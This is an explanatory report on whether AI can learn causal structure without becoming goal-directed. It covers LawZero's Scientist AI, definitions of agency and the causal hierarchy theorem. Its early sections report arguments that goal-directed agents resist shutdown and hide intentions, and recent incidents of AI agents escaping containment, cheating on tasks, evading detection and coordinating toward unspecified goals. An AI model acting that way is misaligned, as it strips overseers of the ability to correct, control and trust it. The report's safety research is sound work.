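# Non-agentic causal AI: can a system learn causal structure without becoming goal-directed?

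## The question, and the causal and probabilistic terms it needs

Non-agentic causal AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that learns how the world works, including what causes what, but does not have or pursue goals. Here, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. A chess program, for example, picks a move because it makes a win more likely. A predictor takes a question and returns a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain, without choosing that figure for its effects.

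People who propose such systems think very capable agents would be dangerous but still want the forecasts and scientific hypotheses that very capable AI could supply. So they ask whether a system could have this knowledge without having goals. The question is unsettled. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) says it is debated whether an AI system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent.

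### The worry about goals

The argument that goals are risky in themselves goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with harmless goals can still do harm, because certain tendencies will appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent with a final goal that reaches some way into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent keeps running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival as such. It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it still has that goal next year, which gives it a reason to resist correction. Money, computing power and knowledge help with nearly everything, so it has a reason to acquire them too. Almost any final goal gives an agent these same reasons, which Bostrom calls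 instrumental convergence. His orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on an intelligent system having decent aims.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, conclude that an agent that aims to keep operating has a reason to stop people from switching it off and, while it is weaker than they are, to hide that intention.

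Several philosophers doubt this inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to survival. What serves one goal need not serve the agent's whole set of goals, so the inference fails without assumptions about which goals are in the set and how much each weighs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, worked out which choices rationality would favour if an agent's desires were drawn at random. Such an agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping its options open,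 but not towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Gallow's conclusion that one should give no better than even odds to choices that promote survival.

Nobody has shown that almost any goal leads to a bid for control. A weaker but still worrying claim survives the criticism, which is that people will find it hard to correct an agent that tends to hold on to its desires and options. Tarsney thinks the convergence claim contains some truth but often has little predictive value. He adds that it has more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents that worried people have in mind. More concrete evidence comes from recent incidents, discussed in Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody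 had specified. Bengio hypothesises that this behaviour comes from two stages of training, in which systems first learn to imitate text whose writers were pursuing goals and are then rewarded, through trial and error, for getting results.

All these arguments start from a system that already has a final goal, because survival and resources are useful only as means to one. The orthogonality thesis pairs levels of intelligence with goals, so it leaves open whether a system could be intelligent and have no goal. Bostrom does mention David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a system with only beliefs would never act, however many beliefs it acquired. But his view is about motivation, and engineers can't use it to determine whether training a large network will produce only beliefs.

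### Causal models and the three questions they answer

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines how it depends on its direct causes and on chance. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write the mechanism as v = f(pa, η), where pa stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of the variable v, and η for independent random noise. They take the formalism from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

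The rest of this report uses an invented example. Patients arrive at a hospital with an illness that is equally likely to be mild or severe. Z denotes its severity. Doctors give a treatment, X, to 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Recovery, Y, depends on both severity and treatment.

| Chance of recovery | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe cases | 0.5 | 0.3 |
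| All patients, as observed | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| All patients, under intervention | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The third row gives the recovery rates observed among patients who did and did not have the treatment. Since doctors mostly treat severe cases, 80 per cent of treated patients are severe, and the recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Only 20 per cent of untreated patients are severe, and their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Anyone who sees only these two figures will think the treatment does harm.

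The bottom row shows what would follow from an action. Suppose the hospital treats everybody. In the model, this means deleting the mechanism by which doctors choose, setting X to "treated" from outside, and leaving every other mechanism alone. Such a setting is called an intervention and is written do(X = treated). Severity no longer influences who gets treated, so half of the treated patients are mild cases and half are severe, and the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the hospital treats nobody, the rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. The observed figures are also accurate, but they compare the patients doctors chose to treat with those they chose not to treat.

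A counterfactual question is about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a severe patient had the treatment and recovered. Would this patient have recovered without it? The recovery rates in the table cannot settle that, because the answer also depends on how noise determines each outcome. Suppose that each patient has one hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that a severe patient recovers with treatment if the number is below 0.5 and without treatment if it is below 0.3. This patient's number must be below 0.5, so the chance that it is also below 0.3 is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Now suppose instead that each patient has two independent numbers, one for the treated outcome and one for the untreated. Recovery with treatment then gives no information about the untreated outcome, and the answer is 0.3. Both mechanisms would produce the same hospital records and the same results in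 any clinical trial, so counterfactual answers need assumptions about mechanisms that go beyond any table of rates.

None of these calculations requires a preference for recovery over death. A doctor who treats everyone because 0.70 is more than 0.55 adds that preference, and someone who wanted the patients to die could use the same two numbers to decide against treatment.

### Prior, posterior, latent variable and loss

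A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the set that results from updating the prior on that evidence by Bayes' rule. Before anyone opens a patient's file, the probability that the case is severe is 0.5. The file shows that the patient was treated, so the posterior probability that the case is severe is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same rule applies to whole theories. Each theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start with more weight. A prediction is then the average of the theories' predictions, using their posterior weights.

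Suppose that the hospital never recorded severity. Severity is then a latent variable, one that nobody observes but that a theory includes because it helps explain the observations. One theory contains the hidden severity and the mechanisms of the example. A rival theory has no hidden variable, and in it the treatment simply lowers recovery from 0.70 to 0.58. Each record is equally probable under both theories, so a million more records of this kind would not change the relative weights set by the prior. A prior that favours shorter theories gives the rival more weight, even though the rival is wrong in this example. With equal weights, the average recovery rate across the two theories is (0.70 + 0.58)/2 = 0.64 if everyone is treated and (0.55 + 0.70)/2 = 0.625 if no one is. These averages are close to indifferent between the two policies, which is about what the records justify.

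A human scientist with two theories equally consistent with past observations would want to run a trial. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that their system would instead average across the theories and have no drive to find out more. The 2025 paper treats this averaging as a safety feature, because ordinary training lets a network put all its belief in one of several equally good explanations, and a harmful action may look harmless under that explanation.

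A training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from what its designers want, and training reduces it through many small adjustments to the network. The common choice for probabilities is the log loss, which is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. Of the treated patients, 58 per cent recover, so forecasting 0.58 for each of them gives an average loss of about 0.68, while forecasting 0.70 gives about 0.71. Training on these records therefore pushes the network towards 0.58, which answers the question about seeing. The network would give the same figure to a doctor who asked about acting, unless something in the data or the question marked the difference.

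In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. But nobody can compute the exact posterior over theories of the whole world, and a network can only approximate it.

### The Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a system of this kind is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his Montreal nonprofit, LawZero. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI resembles older proposals for "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, and "tool" AI, which only computes what its user asks for.

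The design first appeared in the February 2025 paper and has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the observations and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the weighted theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all three of intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, so they aim to keep the intelligence, narrow the affordances and remove the goals. They made this case without equations and conceded that the methods they had in mind for sampling causal theories had so far worked only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

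The redesign came out in July 2026, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case. Its central component is a single network, the Predictor. In a sample exchange from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability, 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next in a text, so it can give a high probability to a false sentence that people often repeat. To separate the truth of a statement from how often people say it, LawZero would rewrite the training data so that "someone said X" is distinct from "X is true", a step it calls contextualization. The truth of X then becomes a latent variable, much like severity in the hospital records. A second component, the Explainer, generates latent statements that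 might matter to a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, controls which questions are asked and which answers are released. It withholds an answer when the Predictor's own estimate of the risk of harm from releasing it is too high.

The formal argument in the 2026 paper depends above all on a property of training called consequence-invariance, which means that neither the loss nor any update depends on the effects the Predictor's answers would have in the world. From this and further assumptions, the paper proves that training has only a small chance of yielding a dangerous Predictor. The proof covers goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds around it. The paper describes a system that does not yet exist, and it specifies contextualization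 only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

For a system like this to have causal knowledge without goals, several conditions must hold. There must be a definition of agency that someone could apply to an actual network. The system must learn what causes what from data others collected, since it runs no experiments, and it must learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. Its answers must stay honest even when releasing them changes what they predict. Training must ignore the consequences of the answers, and there must be some reason to think that a goal won't arise in the network by accident, which might happen even with such training. Even if all these conditions hold, a short program that queries the predictor for the best action and then carries it out may turn the combined system into an agent.

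## What makes a system an agent

An agent, in the sense used so far, chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. This is hard to check because a trained network comes with no record of why it produces a given output.

Computer scientists have never agreed on a test for whether a system is an agent. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings complained that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of agency as a spectrum to them, because they described a weak notion of agency and a stronger one. The weak notion covers any system that runs on its own, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief and intention.

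Anyone who wants a predictor without agency needs a definition of agency that can distinguish systems that look alike. Four systems make a reasonable test of such a definition. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than its setting. A weather model takes today's measurements and returns a probability of rain tomorrow. A chess engine searches possible continuations and plays the move with the best prospects. A move-grader is a network that takes a chess position and a legal move and returns a grade, such as the probability that the player making the move will win. The move-grader resembles the weather model because both return a number, but it also contains most of what a chess engine needs.

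### Agency as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. On this view, calling something an agent means that the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola and a wish to reach the ground doesn't, so we gain nothing by attributing that wish to the stone.

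Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, together with the assumption that the system mostly picks the best action for that score. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

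P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over all the goal descriptions by their prior weights, and D is the same average over all the mappings.

Their test bed is a small grid in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon has one goal description. The device descriptions are rules that set the next move based on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead, and more than 100 trillion of these rules are deterministic. Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes ten steps across empty floor towards the red balloon, with the other balloons far behind it. The red goal has a prior weight of 1/4, and averaging over all possible error rates gives ten correct moves out of ten a probability of 1/11, so G is about 0.023. A device faces the same situation at all ten steps, and averaging over all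 the ways of responding to it gives D = 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or about 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.87. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues found that some paths were classified as those of agents and others as those of devices. A triangle can switch goals now and then and still count as an agent.

The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A chess engine is clearly an agent, and so is a network that plays without looking ahead, such as the paper's example, the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Its mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. But a neural weather model also has a long list of weights, and the goal of matching tomorrow's weather is just as short.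 By this reasoning, the weather model and the move-grader are agents too, with accuracy as their goal. Such a goal may be harmless, so to judge whether a system is dangerous, one would have to know what its goal is about as well as how likely it is to be an agent.

The result also depends on the prior. Suppose shorter programs get more weight, as shorter theories do in the prior that Bengio and colleagues use. A device can then be a general planning program with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour agency. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising computing time. But the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in goal descriptions, so everything may then look like an agent. The suggested remedy is to double the penalty on the length of goals, but no observation of a system could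 show whether doubling is the right correction.

### Agency as adaptation

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their reason is that someone who relies only on observed behaviour can mistake luck for purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

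A series of causal experiments can test whether a system is an agent. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and steps left or right on ice. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left, so it chooses right.

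1. List the variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Give each one a second variable for its mechanism. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the placement of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.30, and the mouse switches to the left. It also switches if the ice sends it the wrong way three times in four. Draw one arrow to the decision rule from the placement of the cheese and another from the slipping.
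3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position and vary the slipping again. The mouse no longer responds, so the ice mattered to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that anyone could remove, so the response to the cheese's placement stands.
4. Cut the mouse's choice off from its position and vary the placement of the cheese again. The mouse no longer responds, so it had been responding for the sake of what its choice would bring about.
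5. Label the choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal, because the arrow between their mechanisms passed both checks.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set any mechanism. Both assumptions are realistic for a simulated mouse, but for a network that answers questions about the whole world, the procedure is useful mostly as a thought experiment.

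An installed thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In general, a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, also counts as an agent only when its training process is included. A chess engine that searches can adapt without retraining, since it will choose different moves if someone enters new rules.

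A weather model also passes if its training is included, but only with respect to its score. If its trainers changed the scoring rule to favour high figures, training would produce higher forecasts. But if publishing a forecast of rain began to cause rain, a model trained on old records would forecast as before, because its training doesn't depend on how forecasts affect the weather. Its goal is therefore the score, not the weather. The same is true of a move-grader trained on old games. Someone building a predictor needs to know whether it aims at a score or at the world, and this can't be determined from the probability that it is an agent.

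The test can also reveal an aim that an ordinary diagram leaves out. Content recommenders may gain clicks by nudging users towards more extreme, and so more predictable, opinions. One earlier proposal to prevent this was to have the recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from data on users' past behaviour. If users' opinions had responded differently to what they saw, the data would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommendations. The recommender therefore adapts to its own influence on opinion, even if it never receives a live click. Training a system on past data doesn't guarantee that it lacks such an aim if the data include people's reactions to its outputs.

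### A number for goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Dennett's idea to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Agents can be competent or clumsy, so a goal alone doesn't say what to expect. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids any assumption beyond the goal and the level of competence. With a single choice among n options, this gives option d a probability p(d) proportional to exp(β × U(d)). U(d) is the expected utility of d, and β stands for competence: at zero the choice is random, and at very high values the best option is almost certain. Then

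MEG = max over β of E[ln p(d)] − ln(1/n)

where E averages over the choices the system really makes.

A mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β also gives a predicted probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident in either direction.

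MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a goal square and a cliff. When they raised the share of random moves in a good policy from one in ten to six in ten, its score with respect to the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.04. When they added more goal squares, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, because success had become easier to achieve by accident, and was 18.9 with four. A version of the measure that searches over many possible goals stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so still resembled determined pursuit of a narrower goal.

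MEG is zero whenever a system's outputs have no causal effect on what the goal concerns. A weather model therefore scores zero for every goal concerning the weather, as long as no one's response to a forecast changes the weather. A thermostat can score up to ln 2, or 0.69, per reading, and a chess engine can score up to ln 30, or 3.4, in a position with 30 legal moves. These scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat that takes one reading a minute could outscore an engine playing a perfect 40-move game in under four hours. MEG measures the evidence that a goal is present, not how dangerous the system is.

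The choice of variables matters here too. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, if the goals considered are flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it writes would therefore tell us little. An evaluator has to choose events beyond the text, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong ones. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and it leads them into different parts of the environment.

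### LawZero's three pillars

The definition behind the Scientist AI is broader and less exact. Fornasiere and colleagues treat affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as matters of degree, and call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. A weighing scale has hardly any affordances because it can only display weights. A language model with internet access has more, since it can send emails and run code. They define intelligence as acquiring and using knowledge efficiently, which includes memory and reasoning.

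Bengio and colleagues use a person with locked-in syndrome as an example of a complete lack of affordances, since such a person may be highly intelligent but can't act on the world. An AI system on an isolated computer can still affect the world indirectly, because its operators read what it writes and may act on it.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry, in that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. They argue that a classifier trained with the log loss isn't goal-directed, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. But a classifier does have a preference if its trainers artificially put double weight on one class.

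Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days like today. A forecast that gives rain a probability of q has an average log loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. If we swap the labels "rain" and "dry", the best forecast becomes 0.7, which still matches the frequency. If the loss on rainy days counts double, the average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Whichever class has the extra weight gets too high a probability.

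The extra weight may not amount to a preference about the weather. The forecaster overstates the chance of rain, but it would do so even if its forecasts prevented rain. Breaking a symmetry can thus mean either a fixed bias in what a system reports or an aim to bring about some outcome in the world, and only the second meets the definition of agency as adaptation. A fixed bias may still be dangerous, because a guardrail that always underestimates harm will let harmful actions through, whether or not anything in it favours harm.

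The pillars mostly match common sense on the four cases. A thermostat favours one temperature, can only switch a heater on or off, and has almost no intelligence. A weather model is more intelligent in a narrow way and favours no outcome. A chess engine strongly favours winning and can act only on a board. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the pillars in words and give no scale for any of them, so comparing the engine with the thermostat is a matter of judgement. They say that a language model trained to match human text has no goals as long as it only predicts that text, but that reinforcement learning or surrounding software can easily give it goals.

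### When a grader becomes a player

The main objection appeared in 2025, in a forum thread under the announcement of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues. Responding to the contrast between the chess program and the classifier, a commenter wrote that it would be easy to train a network to classify chess moves by quality. If its outputs are called moves instead of classifications, the same network is a chess player. A language model is likewise "merely" predicting the next piece of text. If almost any system looks non-agentic from some perspective, we learn very little from finding one.

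A network called SentiMATE is close to the commenter's example. According to ZME Science, researchers trained it on commentaries from 2,700 chess games to judge the quality of moves. It learned the basic rules and several strategies, and could play, though poorly compared with the best chess programs.

A calculation with MEG shows what the relabelling changes. Suppose a position has two legal moves, only one of which wins, and a grader gives the winning move the higher grade 80 per cent of the time. If the grades go into an archive, they affect no game, and the MEG score for winning is zero. If a line of code plays the higher-graded move, the score is 0.19, the same as the mouse's. The network's weights are the same in both cases, but the causal diagram for the second has an extra arrow from the grades to the game. The line of code adds a preference to the grades, as the doctor in the hospital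 example added one to the recovery rates.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a very similar arrangement called actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning. A critic grades the available actions, and an actor takes the one with the highest grade. By their test, the critic's goal is for its grades to match the reward that follows, and the actor's goal is only a high grade. Yet the two together steer the world towards reward. They say that an analyst who treated the actor as a mere mechanism and examined only the critic would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world. So a grader can have no goal beyond accuracy while the system around it has one.

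One participant replied to the objection by looking at how a system is trained. In this view, the risk that training produces a dangerous agent grows with how much the training depends on outcomes and how long a period those outcomes cover. The risk also grows when the system gets quick and frequent reactions to what it does, and when its outputs must work through a long chain of outside events to produce the outcome that trainers score. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. Reinforcement learning on today's language models is many steps less extreme. At the other extreme are systems whose training objective depends directly on their outputs and not on what the outputs cause. This last kind of training could still produce an agent, for example by copying the outputs of an existing one, but the participant thought such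 cases were unrepresentative.

Elsewhere in the thread, someone claimed that a system is an agent if people intend to act on its advice in any way. The reply was that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent has to give different outputs to people who will respond differently. An oracle's answers depend on something like truth, which stays the same however people plan to use the answers. The argument excluded self-fulfilling predictions.

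This gives a test that the move-grader can pass. Suppose an operator decides always to play the move with the lowest grade. An agent that wanted to win and knew the plan would invert its grades. A grader that only tracks the truth would return the same grades as before and lose. Under the ordinary rule of playing the highest-graded move, the truthful grader wins games, but only because of a rule that its owner can read, change or delete. The objection is therefore right about the combined system but much weaker against the network alone. This does not settle whether a predictor trained only for truth could still exert pressure on the world when people use it in the obvious way, say by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. The thread ended with that question unanswered.

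### Reference frames and matters of degree

The trouble with the move-grader may be general. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame. They use a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice.

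A boundary around a learning system might include the whole network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model contains, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their causal test. If the model omits the real goal, the test labels that goal's direct causes as goals, and if the model omits the real decision, the test labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A frozen policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but it is also a single function that never changes. That is why AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent under the intentional stance, whereas a frozen policy generally fails the causal test.

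Goals are the hardest case, because every system with outputs acts as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A utility function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour. In a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) concludes that a description in terms of values and beliefs can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, which would include the broken thermostat. An extra principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Candidates mentioned by Abel and colleagues are a preference for simple goals and Dennett's appeal to usefulness.

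Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and argue for this philosophically, without a formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. Speed is also relative to a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures against the road. They also suggest that people might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. For an AI system that people fear might act against them, the natural frame treats events outside the computer as the possible goals. We still need to state the boundary each time, because the definitions apply most naturally to different things.

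| Definition | What it judges | Grader whose grades go into an archive | Same grader choosing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The behaviour of whatever lies inside the boundary | An agent that aims at accuracy | An agent that aims at winning |
| Adaptation test | The network alone, or the network with its training | Alone, no agent; with training, aims at its score | Alone, no agent; with training, aims at winning |
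| MEG | The outputs and the events they affect | Zero for winning | Above zero for winning |
| Three pillars | The whole system, since affordances depend on its connections | Favours no result | Favours winning, and can act on the board |

Bengio and colleagues propose that a system's degree of agency can help distinguish a dangerous competitor from a useful tool, so they don't need a sharp line between agents and everything else. The degree of agency can guide design when a change lowers it in every reasonable frame. Deleting the line of code that plays the top-graded move does this, as does cutting a system's internet access. Training on records instead of results usually does too, except in cases like the recommender. LawZero takes this last idea further by requiring consequence-invariance, which means that training ignores the effects of the system's answers.

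Treating agency as a matter of degree is less helpful when one system has more of one pillar but less of another. The Scientist AI is meant to be far more intelligent than a chess engine but have far weaker goals, and no one has worked out how much weaker the goals must be to offset the added intelligence. The commenter who raised the chess objection agreed that agency is a spectrum and guessed that the proposed measures all make a system less agentic, but expected basically all of them to stop working at superhuman capabilities.

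Another participant in the thread suggested that a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, such as finding a cure for cancer, because agency seems useful for getting things done. If more computing power also makes agency more likely to emerge, a developer who must reach a fixed level of ability could lose some or all of the benefit of the safer method. The participant thought the net effect might depend on the ability, and that finding out might take experiments.

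## Whether a system can learn causes without acting

Records show which things occur together, but they often don't show which one causes the other. The usual way to find out is to change one thing and see whether the other changes. This raises an objection to any causal AI that doesn't act. If the system only reads records, it will learn only correlations. If it runs experiments to learn causes, it is choosing actions for what they will reveal, as an agent does. By this argument, the Scientist AI would either fail to learn causes or become the kind of system LawZero wants to avoid.

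Judea Pearl gave the best-known version of the premise in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop owner who wants to know what will happen if the price doubles can't find out from past sales alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways not reflected in those sales. Pearl adds that a better training objective won't help, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, will learn only associations.

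### Three theories that fit the same records

Suppose we have records of two variables, X and Y, which can each be 0 or 1. Each is 1 in half of the records, and the two are equal in 90 per cent of them. At least three theories fit these records perfectly.

| Theory | Chance of Y = 1 in records with X = 1 | Chance of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | Chance of X = 1 under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
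| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner might ignore the hidden variable and give even odds to "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". The chance of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X. The learner averages the two and reports 0.7, which is wrong under both theories. As with the hospital records, more observational data won't change the odds.

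One experiment does change the odds. Set X to 1 and look at Y. If Y is 1, the probability that X causes Y rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If Y is 0, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. We can also calculate in advance how much the learner should expect to find out. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability p. A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit. The expected information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty it would have on average if it already knew the direction:

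H(0.7) − [H(0.9) + H(0.5)]/2 = 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits

Determining the direction takes one bit of information, and a single trial provides only a small part of it. But if ten trials give Y = 1 nine times, the odds that X causes Y are about 40 to 1. Setting X can't distinguish "Y causes X" from the hidden variable, since both predict a 0.5 probability that Y = 1, so someone has to set Y to tell them apart.

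### Markov equivalence and the causal hierarchy theorem

Causal graphs draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables, so independences in the records can't tell them apart. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two such chains. In the forward chain, X causes Z and Z causes Y. In the backward chain, Y causes Z and Z causes X. In both, once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. The mechanisms can also be chosen so that both chains produce the same records. With these mechanisms, if each link passes its value on correctly 90 per cent of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward one.

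A system can learn the direction of some causal arrows from passive records. Suppose burglaries and power surges both set off an alarm and are otherwise unrelated. Among nights when the alarm rang, a surge makes a burglary less likely, because it already explains the noise. A chain running through the alarm in either direction would not produce this pattern, so if there are no hidden variables, the system can infer that both arrows point into the alarm.

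Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three layers of questions, about seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. For almost every causal model, complete knowledge of a lower layer leaves some questions at a higher layer unanswered. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, since for any model, some other model gives the same observations but different results under intervention.

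The proof shows how to build the other model. If the variables depend on one another, we can replace all the arrows with a single hidden cause that sets every variable at once. If they don't, we can add a causal effect that happens not to show up in the data. For example, suppose each patient flips two fair coins and takes a drug only if the coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without the drug. The drug would also cure patients who flip tails and then heads, but they never take it because their coins don't match. The records show a recovery rate of one half both with and without the drug, so it looks useless. Giving it to everyone would raise the rate to three quarters.

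The theorem limits what a learner can conclude from a given kind of data, whether or not the learner collected that data itself. Answering questions about interventions requires some knowledge about interventions, but that knowledge can come from assumptions or from other people's experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues state that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference.

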